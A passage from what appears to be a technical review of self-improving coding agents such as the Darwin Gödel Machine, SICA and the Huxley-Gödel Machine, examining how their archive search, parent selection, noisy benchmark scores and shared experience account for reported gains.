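Even if the difference is real, branching widely may help by limiting the damage from noisy scores rather than by providing stepping stones. Suppose an agent that can solve 35 percent of tasks scores 45 percent by luck. Greedy search branches from it until another agent scores higher, even if the archive already contains better agents. The full system soon branches from others, because each working child reduces the lucky agent's weight. Retesting the leading agents before choosing a parent might give greedy search some of the same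 benefit.

The fixed-editor version tests the effect of self-editing. It keeps the archive and the selection rule, but the starting agent makes every change. It improved early and then levelled off, finishing 11 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 10 behind on Polyglot. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' argument that the gains from self-editing compound.

Another possible explanation is that the full system had more agents to choose from. On SWE-bench, 41 of its 80 attempts (51.3 percent) produced a working agent, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5 percent) for both the fixed-editor and latest-only versions. Better editors may have caused this difference, which would still be a benefit of self-editing, but it doesn't mean that each working child was a bigger improvement. A later analysis by He, based on the experiment logs that Zhang and colleagues released, supports this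 more modest interpretation.

The latest-only version also edits itself, so self-editing alone doesn't raise viability. If nothing prevents an agent from getting worse at coding, it may also get worse at editing itself.

More working agents also mean more testing. The full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as the fixed-editor and latest-only runs, which cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues respond that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls. That argument is fair if the two controls had stalled for good, but all three runs stopped after 80 attempts, and each control could have made roughly twice as many for the price of the full run.

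### A greedy counterpart: the Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), which appeared a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine, describes SICA, an agent that also edits its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. The best agent so far always makes the next change, starting from its own code.

In SICA, the agent reads the archive of earlier versions and their results, then chooses an improvement and implements it, without a separate model for diagnosis. It therefore controls more of its own improvement than an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but the search has only one starting point.

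"Best" doesn't mean the highest benchmark score alone. Robeyns and colleagues rank agents by

U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time/300 s)),

where cost and time are per task, and they halve the result if the agent runs out of time. A cheaper and faster agent can therefore beat a better coder. In the published run, the agent from iteration 14 solved 53 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the one from iteration 12 solved 44 percent. A rough calculation from their average results, which weights the four benchmarks equally and ignores the time-out penalty, gives the earlier agent a slightly higher utility, 0.67 against 0.66.

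SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17 to 53 percent over 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000. It fell from 44 to 27 percent at iteration 13 and peaked in the next iteration. By the same rough calculation, the weak agent from iteration 13 ranked below several earlier ones, so the search would have gone back to one of those instead of using the weak agent as a stepping stone.

Part of the gain came from the five-minute time limit, which Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge probably lowered the starting score. They also acknowledge that much of the early progress came from making the agent faster and cheaper. The changes helped little on hard maths and science questions. The agent often passed these to o3-mini, which was already good at them, and extra steps meant to encourage reasoning may have hindered that model.

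Robeyns and colleagues also report that the agent's first ideas strongly influenced its later ones. A run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to produce variations on it. The archive contained the failed versions as examples of what to avoid, but they didn't reliably lead the agent to something new. Branching more widely might reduce this problem.

SICA's 53 percent can't be compared directly with the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, because the systems used different SWE-bench tasks, time limits and starting agents. It therefore doesn't show that greedy search does as well for a third of the cost. Zhang and colleagues present their greedy control as a version of SICA's approach in their own setting, but it differs from the Darwin Gödel Machine only in how it chooses the parent, so it doesn't test what SICA gains from reading its archive.

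Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) ran SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified as baselines for their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Their best agents scored 50 and 53.33 percent respectively, a difference of two tasks if the test set had 60. The scores were this close even though SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45 percent of its budget.

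## What the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs show

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores rose a lot, but that doesn't show why its edits worked. Most edits start from o1's diagnosis of one task that the parent failed. The edits may have helped because the diagnoses were right, or they may have been good or bad more or less by chance while the search kept building on the good ones. Zhang and colleagues published logs that record each agent's parent, the failure that prompted the edit, and the agent's result on every task it attempted. Rong He used these logs to test these two explanations.

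### Did edits repair the failures behind them?

If the diagnosis guides an edit, the edit should repair the failure that prompted it (its target) more often than it repairs the parent's other failures. He calls this difference in repair rates directedness.

The search program picks the target at random from the tasks the parent failed, which makes a fair comparison possible. Suppose the parent failed 40 of the tasks that its child later attempts, and the child solves 4 of those 40. If the edit is unrelated to the target, the target is as likely as any other failure to be among the 4, so the chance that the child solves it is 4/40, or 10 percent. Adding these chances over all edits gives the number of repaired targets to expect from undirected edits. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of each task's difficulty, because the program was as likely to pick an easy failure as a hard one.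 The idea follows Luria and Delbrück's 1943 experiment, which tested whether bacteria mutate in response to the viruses that kill them or independently of them.

The logs cover the full system, the fixed-editor control and the latest-only control, but not the greedy one. They contain 145 edits that allow the comparison:

| Run | Edits | Repaired their target | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
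| SWE-bench, full system | 23 | 0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench, fixed editor | 15 | 2 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench, latest-only | 19 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Polyglot, full system | 53 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Polyglot, fixed editor | 16 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Polyglot, latest-only | 19 | 2 | 2.5 |
| All runs | 145 | 12 | 16.4 |

Edits repaired 8.3 percent of the failures they targeted and 11.6 percent of the parents' other failures. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 points, so there is no sign that edits did better on their targets and no good evidence that they did worse. If the diagnosis had raised the targets' repair rate by 10 points, roughly doubling it, the test would have had a 96 percent chance of detecting the rise. The chance would have been 72 percent for a 6-point rise, so the data cannot rule out a small effect.

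The edits are not independent of each other, because each result affects which parents the search picks later. He therefore used a test that remains valid in this situation and works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on every edit repairing its target, at odds that are fair if edits are undirected. Each edit multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(y − q),

where y is 1 if the edit repaired its target and 0 if not, q is the share of the parent's failures that it repaired, and λ is the size of the bet. In a fair game, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. Here the average over 20 bet sizes ended at 0.15.

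The system's design makes this result less surprising. o1 is prompted to propose a general improvement, and the agent that implements it isn't shown the failure. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 diagnosed three different failures in two software projects and each time proposed letting the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. A change like this may help with nearly every task, in which case it would show no directedness, even if the diagnosis was correct and the change very useful.

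In the SWE-bench attempts, edits that started from a goal written by the designers raised the score by 0.34 points on average, and edits based on a diagnosis of a particular failure raised it by 0.33. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that diagnosing a particular failure had little advantage over a sensible general instruction.

Looking only at the surviving agents can also make a designer's goal seem more effective than it was. When the goal was to stay within the model's context limit, every child that worked well enough for further testing hit that limit on fewer tasks than its parent. But only 18 percent of attempts with this goal produced a child that worked that well, compared with 40 percent of other attempts. When He counted all attempts, the goal had no significant effect on the chance of getting a working child with fewer context problems.

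### What a typical edit did

In the full SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6. Over 39 edits, the score changed by an average of +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The standard error of that average is about 1.2 points, so the true average could well be zero. The average change was −0.7 points with the fixed editor and +0.1 in the latest-only run.

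A one-point gain is also far too small to detect in a single evaluation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the same agent's scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Detecting a one-point gain takes about 36 runs of the benchmark, according to a power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine tested each agent once, usually on far fewer than 500 tasks.

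The latest-only run gives separate evidence about the average edit because it doesn't select agents by score. Its first agent scored 20 percent, and no later agent scored above 23.3 percent. If each of the run's 26 working edits had added half a percentage point, the last agent would have scored 13 points higher than the first. By one estimate, the run rules out an average gain of more than about half a point per edit, but a smaller gain is possible.

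### A simulation in which edits have no average benefit

Could a search reach 50 percent with edits that, on average, don't help? To find out, He simulated the SWE-bench runs.

The simulation requires an estimate of how much the edits' true effects vary, apart from noise in the scores. In the latest-only run, changes in score from parent to child had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If those edits had no effect, this is the noise in the difference between two scores, and the noise in a single score is 3.3/√2, or about 2.3 points. Removing the noise from the full run's standard deviation of 7.2 points leaves √(7.2² − 3.3²), or about 6.4 points, of real variation.

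Each simulated run of the full system then goes as follows:

1. The run starts with one agent that solves 20 percent of tasks.
2. The program picks a parent with the Darwin Gödel Machine's own selection rule.
3. A random draw determines whether the edit produces a working child, with the same success rate as in the real run.
4. A working child's true score is its parent's true score plus a random change. These changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, which shrinks as the parent gets closer to a perfect score.
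5. The program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2.3 points to get the measured score, and stores the child under the original archive rules.
6. After 80 attempts, the program records the highest measured score.

He simulated each of the three versions 2,000 times, with these results:

| Version | Median best score | Middle 90 percent of simulated runs | Observed best score |
|---|---|---|---|
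| Full system | 0.51 | 0.37–0.65 | 0.50 |
| Fixed editor | 0.44 | 0.31–0.59 | 0.39 |
| Latest-only | 0.24 | 0.23–0.27 | 0.23 |

The best score rises because the search builds more often on children that scored well. If the changes in score follow a bell curve, about one in six is a gain of at least 6.4 points. A run with 41 working children would have six or seven such gains, and five gains of 6.4 points in a single lineage would take an agent from 20 to 52 percent.

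Selection among undirected edits is enough to explain the observed scores, but that doesn't mean it is what happened. The sizes of the edits' effects came from the same runs that the simulation reproduces, which makes a match more likely. The simulated scores also vary so much that the full system could have finished anywhere from 37 to 65 percent without contradicting the model. A process in which edits help slightly on average would probably fit too.

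The noise estimate may also be too low. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation between identical runs was about 0.7 to 1.8 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to roughly 2 to 5 points on 60 tasks. If the stronger agents in the full run had noisier scores than the weak ones in the latest-only run, the real effects of edits varied by less than 6.4 points, and there were smaller real differences between agents to select on.

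The edits were "undirected" in that the logs don't show that the language model could predict which changes would help, or that showing it a particular failure made it better at repairing that failure. The edits still weren't random changes to the code, which would nearly always break it. They often worked and sometimes helped a great deal.

The simulation also shows that scores can rise without stepping stones. In this model, the effect of an edit doesn't depend on which features the parent has, so a weak agent has no hidden potential that would make it a stepping stone. The median run still reaches 51 percent. The real archive may have contained stepping stones, but the rise in scores is not evidence for them. The analysis doesn't include a simulation of greedy search, so it doesn't show how much the choice of parent matters when edits behave like this.

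### Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

In the latest-only simulation, edits have no real effect, so the agent's true score stays at 20 percent. Its best measured score still reaches 24 percent, because that is the highest of about 26 noisy measurements of the same ability. The real run's 23 percent is therefore not evidence that the agent improved.

This bias, which statisticians call the winner's curse, affects any search that reports its top score. Each measured score is the true score plus an error, and the highest scorer is likely to be an agent with a lucky error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model its size. If K candidates have independent errors, the winner's score is too high by an average of

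κ · e² / √(s² + e²),

where e is the standard deviation of the errors, s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve (about 1.77 for 16 draws). With 16 equally good agents and errors of 2.3 points, the winner's score is about 4.1 points too high. If the agents' true scores vary by 6.4 points, the figure falls to about 1.4, because the winner is then more likely to be really better. The bias is worst when the candidates hardly differ.

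These figures include only the noise from rerunning an agent on the same tasks. Selection also favours agents that happen to suit the search tasks better than other tasks. The Polyglot results are consistent with this, since the best agent did worse on the full benchmark than on the search tasks, while the starting agent, which had not been selected, did about equally well on both.

Hu and Tang measured the bias in loops where small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 generations, a loop tried four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. They then tested the result on 600 held-out questions. When the loop selected on 16 questions, its final score was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high. In a separate analysis that allowed for luck in the starting instruction's score, the final score with 64 questions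 was about 7 points too high.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also made 80 attempts and scored most of its better SWE-bench agents on 60 tasks, so the 64-question result gives a rough idea of how misleading those scores might be. But coding agents may behave differently from short instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tested its best agents on 140 more tasks, which reduces the effect of any error in the first 60. If an agent's score is 7 points too high on the first 60 tasks and correct on the rest, its score on all 200 is only about 2 points too high.

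A longer search can widen the gap between apparent and real gains. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a prompt optimiser that keeps a pool of earlier candidates, using 16 questions to choose among them. On one classification task, GEPA's own scores showed a gain of 38.8 points after 1,000 evaluation calls, but the real gain was 19.2. After 2,250 calls, the apparent gain had grown to about 45 points, while the real gain was 18.5.

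Testing the first and last versions on 64 questions the search has never used removes the bias on average, though a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points. Improving the search itself is harder. Under one of the stricter rules Hu and Tang tried, the search picked a winner on half the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than keeping the top scorer, perhaps because scores from half the questions are noisier.

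### Self-editing produces more working children

Zhang and colleagues attribute the full system's lead over the fixed editor to compounding, but in the SWE-bench run He found no sign of compounding. Better parents did not produce larger improvements, and the average change in score fell by 2.1 points for every 10 generations. Wang and colleagues, who developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also report a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement.

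Viability, the share of attempts that yield a working agent, did differ. By He's count, it was 49 percent on SWE-bench when agents edited themselves and 33 percent when the starting agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75 and 23 percent.

In the first half of the SWE-bench runs, viability was 43 percent with self-editing and 42 percent with the fixed editor. In the second half, it rose to 55 percent with self-editing and fell to 23 percent with the fixed editor. In a statistical model of both benchmarks, a parent score 10 points higher was associated with about 60 percent lower odds of producing a working child with the fixed editor.

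The starting agent's crude editing tool may be part of the reason, since overwriting whole files probably gets riskier as the agents' code grows. This explanation would also fit the latest-only run, whose agents edited themselves but improved little and had low viability. If so, a fixed editor with a better editing tool might have kept up, but the experiments didn't test one.

The simulated full and fixed-editor runs differ mainly in viability, so the 7-point gap between their median best scores gives a rough idea of how much viability matters. The observed gap was 11 points, but the simulated results vary so widely that chance could easily account for the other 4.

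Rising viability, the share of children that work, is a much weaker form of compounding than edits that improve with each generation. It gives selection more working children to choose from, but can multiply their number by at most about 2.3, because viability started at 43 percent and cannot exceed 100 percent. The evidence comes from one system with one pair of models, and 80 attempts may be too few for better editing skills to show up in the scores.

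### Experiments that control the feedback

Research on prompts had already cast doubt on the value of detailed feedback. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve prompts after seeing its answers to training questions. In some runs they deliberately gave it wrong answer keys. This caused no significant loss of accuracy on any of three datasets, although the tests could reliably detect only large losses. The researchers suggest that most of the benefit came from general advice, such as reasoning step by step, which a model can work out even from false feedback.

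He ran two sets of experiments in which the editor did see the failure directly. In the first, the small model Qwen3-4B revised its own instructions after seeing one question it had failed, along with the correct answer. With 14 of the 27 revised versions, the model then answered that question correctly, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. The edits were clearly aimed at the failure shown, but accuracy over all 180 questions fell by 19 points on average. Much of the drop came from revisions that rewrote a line about answer length and format, after which the model often ran out of space or answered in the wrong form.

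When He planted faulty rules in the instructions, such as one to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten, similar revisions raised accuracy by 5.4 points. A single planted rule caused many failures, so removing it fixed several answers. A revision that repairs one unusual mistake improves accuracy little and can easily break more correct answers than it fixes.

The second set of experiments kept the target question fixed and varied the failure shown to the editor. With Qwen3-4B, showing the target raised the target's repair rate by 20 points compared with showing another failure from the same category. With Phi-4-mini, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant. For an agent that wrote code to answer questions about a shop database, showing a similar failure was as useful as showing the target, because failures of the same kind usually had the same cause. Here too, most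 of the gains on held-out questions came where many failures shared a cause that an edit could remove.

These experiments show that feedback can direct an edit, at least in a small model. They don't explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits showed no sign of being directed. Its editing agent received only o1's general proposal, but it also ran on a much larger model and worked on much harder tasks. Any of these differences could be the reason.

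## Successors that choose parents differently or share experience across the archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores and few children, and it bases most edits on one task that the parent failed. Its successors change one or both of these features. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to predict which agents will have good descendants, and several later systems base each edit on the behaviour of more than one archived agent. The papers report that all of these successors score higher than the systems they build on, but many of the differences amount to a few tasks.

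### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues first posted in October 2025, scores an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It treats an agent's own score as a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve, because a strong coding agent may produce children no better than itself and a mediocre one may start a lineage that keeps improving.

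Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected success rate of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], taken over all agents a′ in the final clade of a,

where U(a′) is the true success rate of a′. This is unknown during the search, so the system estimates it from the tests run so far:

estimate(a) = S / (S + F),

where S and F are the numbers of tasks that agents in the clade have solved and failed. Suppose two agents each have two children, and every agent has attempted 10 tasks:

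| Agent | Own result | Children's results | Clade total | Clade score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 0.40 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 8 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 0.60 |

A has the better score of its own, but B has the better clade.

The search picks parents by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The distribution is centred near the clade's success rate and narrows as results accumulate, so agents with little data still get some chances. If A and B were the only candidates, the search would pick B about 94 percent of the time. A further factor narrows all the distributions as the budget runs out, which makes the search greedier.

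The children are candidates too, and B's better child, with 8 of 10, would usually beat B. A clade's score is a weighted average of the agent's own success rate and its children's clade scores, so an agent that scored worse than its best child's clade always ranks below that clade. The rule mainly demotes high scorers whose children score poorly. It can't identify a promising agent that has no children yet, because that agent's clade score is just its own score.

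The system also separates editing from testing, so at each step it either creates an agent or tests an existing one on a single task. It creates an agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents, averaging 15 tests each. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each promising child 60 tests, so 800 tests could cover as few as 13 agents. A second round of Thompson sampling, based on agents' own results, directs most tests to agents that are doing well.

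### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP could act as a Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program that makes only provably useful changes. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
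- The machine knows the utility function, and searching for proofs uses none of its budget.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit.

In this setting, the machine has access only to the current parent and its newest child, and chooses which to modify next. It can't go back to earlier agents, and the final agent must be one of the last two. Every agent it can still reach is therefore in the clade of the agent it chooses. That agent's CMP equals the expected final result of choosing it, so choosing the agent with the higher CMP is optimal.

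The theorem doesn't cover the search that Wang and colleagues run. Their system can only estimate CMP, which it does by averaging over a clade instead of taking the clade's best member. The machine in the proof also has no archive to return to.

### How well clade scores predict and perform

Wang and colleagues tested the estimate by correlating it with the best score among each agent's descendants. To avoid circularity, they left out the agent's own results and the branch that contained the best descendant. When predictions were weighted by the number of tests behind them, clade scores correlated at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The scores that the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) use correlated at between 0.27 and 0.44. Without the weighting, the clade score's advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.41 and 0.44.

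The comparison also favours clade scores because it takes place after the search has finished, when an agent's other descendants have been tested. Those results don't exist when the search first has to decide whether to build on the agent.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports related evidence from four pools of four parents. In every pool, the highest-scoring parent was not the one whose children improved most on average. If scores and improvement were unrelated, this would happen in all four pools about 32 percent of the time (0.75⁴). Children of high scorers also have less room to improve, and how good the children are matters more to a search than how much they improve on their parents.

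To compare whole searches, Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent, the same models and up to 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

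On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32. Their Polyglot percentages are consistent with 18 and 16 of 59 tasks. Differences of two tasks could easily be noise.

The savings in CPU-hours are much larger, but they probably come more from scheduling than from clade scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs edits and tests in parallel and starts a new job as soon as a processor is free. A search with a different rule for choosing parents could use the same scheduling.

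*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives some independent evidence on clade-based selection. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, clade-based selection did about as well as taking the best of an initial batch of edits. Sonnet 4.5 may solve these problems too easily for any search method to stand out.

In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then tested the evolved agent on 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used. It solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the starting agent and 39.6 percent for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, with the same model. The improvement carried over to new tasks but was modest, and the evolved agent solved one more task than SWE-agent.

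### Group-Evolving Agents: two parents share their records

In an ordinary archive search, a useful tool that appears in one lineage doesn't reach the others. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, address this by choosing parents in groups, which in their experiments are pairs. The search ranks agents by

score · √novelty,

where novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets its four most similar neighbours solve. An agent with a score of 0.60 and a novelty of 0.04 gets 0.120, while one with a score of 0.45 and a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.135. The top two agents become the parents.

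Each parent contributes its past code changes and the record of its attempt at a task it failed. A diagnosing model, OpenAI's o1, reads the combined records and proposes changes for each parent. Each parent then produces its own child, which can draw on what either parent has learned.

Weng and colleagues report 71.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3 percent on Polyglot, against 56.7 and 68.3 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The baseline scores come from their own rerun with closely matched resources, not from the older published result. On SWE-bench, each method created 60 agents, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first 40 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last 20. Each run cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

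The test sets also don't seem to match. The baseline's SWE-bench score of 56.7 percent is possible on 60 tasks (34 solved) but not on 500, while 71.0 percent is possible on 500 but not on 60, so the baseline was probably tested on the smaller set. The 14-point gap is still about twice the standard error of a score on 60 tasks, and the gap on Polyglot is larger, at 20 points. But these figures don't account for variation between searches, which can be considerable.

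The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing records, because Group-Evolving Agents uses a different rule for choosing parents too. Weng and colleagues point out that their best agent combined eight of nine important tools and drew on 17 ancestors, compared with five tools and nine ancestors for the baseline's best agent. The tool count supports their explanation, but the ancestor count is weaker evidence, because showing every child two parents' records gives it more ancestors whether or not they help.

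Another test measured how many iterations it took to fix a bug inserted into an agent's code. Paired agents needed 1.4 on average, and agents working alone needed 5. The partner was a bug-free agent from the same parent group, so its records may have nearly revealed the fix.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine: comparisons as diagnosis

The Mendel Gödel Machine of August 2026 keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade scores and changes what the editing agent sees. Liu and colleagues use three kinds of edit:

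- **Single failure:** The agent sees its attempt at one failed task, as in earlier systems.
- **Same agent, two tasks:** The agent sees its attempts at two tasks, at least one of them failed, and looks for a weakness that explains the pattern.
- **Two agents, same task:** An agent that failed a task sees the attempt of an agent from another lineage, preferably one that succeeded. It adapts the successful behaviour to its own code without copying the other agent's files.

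The search picks at random among the kinds for which it has suitable records. It also favours testing agents on tasks that other agents have failed, to make more comparisons possible. The comparisons reuse existing test records, so they need no extra tests.

Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model in which a task succeeds only if all the features it needs work. If a failed task needs four features and one is broken, an editor that picks a feature at random has a 25 percent chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two features with the first, picking from those two raises the chance to 50 percent. The argument depends on the failures having a common cause, which the editor can't confirm.

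With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 200 tests for each search, the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3, from a start of 68.3. The difference is three tasks. Polyglot shows a much larger gap, and Liu and colleagues also ran their ablations there. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks out of 59:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
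| Starting agent | 30 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (single failures only) | 46 |
| Without two-task comparisons | 47 |
| Without two-agent comparisons | 44 |
| Full Mendel Gödel Machine | 55 |

The two reduced versions each keep one new kind of edit, but neither clearly beats the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has none. The two kinds may work well only together, or the full system may have scored well by chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of these experiments limited how often they could repeat them.

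Compute doesn't explain the difference. The full system took 40 hours on eight H100 GPUs and the Huxley-Gödel Machine took 44, with similar token costs per step. The agent that the full system evolved on Polyglot also did better on other benchmarks. On a subset of SWE-bench Pro, it scored 26.7 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for the starting agent and 13.3 percent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent.

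### Evidence from the whole population

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled test of shared experience. Its system, Population-Centered Evolution (PCE), chooses parents the same way as Group-Evolving Agents but adds a summary of how all tested agents handled the task under diagnosis. A program counts the outcomes, and a model then compares successful and failed attempts, suggests why they differ, and names code files to inspect.

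Of the archive's 17 attempts at one Django task, 6 solved it, 10 ended without any code change and 1 changed only tests. Earlier edits had allowed more retries, but this didn't reliably help. The summary directed the diagnosis to the code that ends an attempt. The resulting child checked for an empty solution and made a limited number of repairs.

Yan and colleagues ran PCE and Group-Evolving Agents with the same DeepSeek models, starting agent and number of children. Over three Polyglot searches, PCE's best agents averaged 99.4 percent on the 60 search tasks, compared with 85.6 percent for Group-Evolving Agents. Over two SWE-bench searches, the averages were 75.0 and 70.0 percent. On larger sets made up mostly of held-out tasks, PCE led by 5.9 points on Polyglot and 3.2 on SWE-bench.

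The ablations separate the effect of the summary from that of the extra analysis. On Polyglot, versions whose diagnosis included outcome counts or observations from the whole population finished between 98.3 and 100 percent. Versions that analysed only the parents' records, or received a separate summary for every agent, finished between 90.0 and 93.3 percent. Comparing the archive's contents seems to help more than simply showing the designer more of them. This fits El and colleagues' finding that a designer did worse when it saw every earlier agent.

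In PCE, even a weak agent that never becomes a parent can be useful, because the search's summaries include it as evidence. This evidence can also come from a small archive. In the Polyglot ablations, every version with population-wide evidence had reached at least 95 percent by the second generation, when the population had at most five agents.

Yan and colleagues present the summaries as a way to combine abilities scattered across the population. On Polyglot, the agents from each search with Group-Evolving Agents collectively solved all 60 tasks, while the best single agent averaged 85.6 percent. Some of this gap is luck, because an agent's results vary between runs. One selected agent from that system averaged 92 percent over five tests but solved every task at least once.

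### Judging code before testing it

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) presents SIFT, a system meant to reduce the resources needed for testing. SIFT asks a language model to compare a new agent's code with the code of up to ten strong agents in the archive, without showing it the benchmark tasks or results. A Bradley–Terry model, which estimates strengths from wins and losses, turns the comparisons into a ranking.

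SIFT picks agent i as a parent with probability proportional to

exp(−r_judge − r_score) / (1 + v),

where the two ranks start at 0 for the best agent and v is the number of times the agent has already been a parent. An agent ranked second on both measures has 14 percent of an unused leader's weight, and one ranked fifth on both has about 0.03 percent. The leader loses its advantage over the second agent after seven turns as a parent. The whole archive is formally available, but low-ranked agents have almost no chance unless the agents above them have been used very often.

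A comparison costs about 4 cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. The search continues while tests run, and an untested child temporarily inherits its parent's score. Most of the speed-up came from this parallel scheduling, and a smaller part came from using the judge to branch early.

With o3-mini solving the tasks, SIFT's best agent scored 35.1 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark after at most 30 edits, and three more runs scored between 32.0 and 35.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine had scored 30.7 percent after 80 edits. The paper reports the cost of SIFT's main run as about $87 in one place and $150 in another. SIFT's best run used GPT-5.4 as the judge. With the weaker GPT-5 mini as judge, SIFT scored 31.6 percent, and without a judge it scored 29.8 percent, so part of the gain seems to come from the stronger model's knowledge. SIFT also used a different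 editing model from the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

Fu and colleagues also compare SIFT's score of 31.1 percent with 30.5 percent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. This comparison is of little use because SIFT's score comes from all 225 tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's seems to come from the 59-task test that Wang and colleagues used.

The judge may be most useful for choosing the final agent. In a search on Terminal-Bench, the highest-scoring agent had solved 19 of 50 tasks, and the agent the judge ranked first had solved 18. On three full evaluations, the judge's choice averaged 36.7 percent and the top scorer averaged 28.1 percent, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2 percent. The judge had flagged that the top scorer's main new feature, a self-checking routine, was off by default. In single searches on SWE-bench, the top two agents chosen with the judge averaged 51.4 percent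 on repeat tests, and the top two from a search without it averaged 46.7 percent.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and asks whether agents could choose which changes to keep without any task tests.

### Better use of the archive or more compute

A larger search budget doesn't explain the main gains from sharing experience. Group-Evolving Agents and its baseline created the same number of agents, and the Mendel and Huxley-Gödel machines ran the same number of tests and made the same number of edits. PCE used 36 percent fewer tokens than Group-Evolving Agents on SWE-bench and 59 percent fewer on Polyglot, including the tokens for its extra analysis.

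The finished agent might still score higher because it spends more on each task. *Harness-Delta Attribution* recommends putting cost limits into the search for this reason and warns that held-out tests alone don't reveal the problem. PCE also does well on this measure, since its agents' attempts, both successful and failed, were shorter than those of Group-Evolving Agents. The comparison of Group-Evolving Agents with the Darwin Gödel Machine matched search costs but not the finished agents' cost per task.

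PCE is therefore the best evidence that a search can get more out of its archive without more compute. The evidence for clade scores is much weaker. None of these experiments shows how much the archive itself adds, because nearly all the systems compared have one and can branch from many of its agents. SICA is the only greedy baseline, and it failed partway through the SWE-bench comparison. The main comparisons also leave out repeated sampling with the starting agent, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues found so effective on Terminal-Bench.

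### Whether the gains last with stronger models

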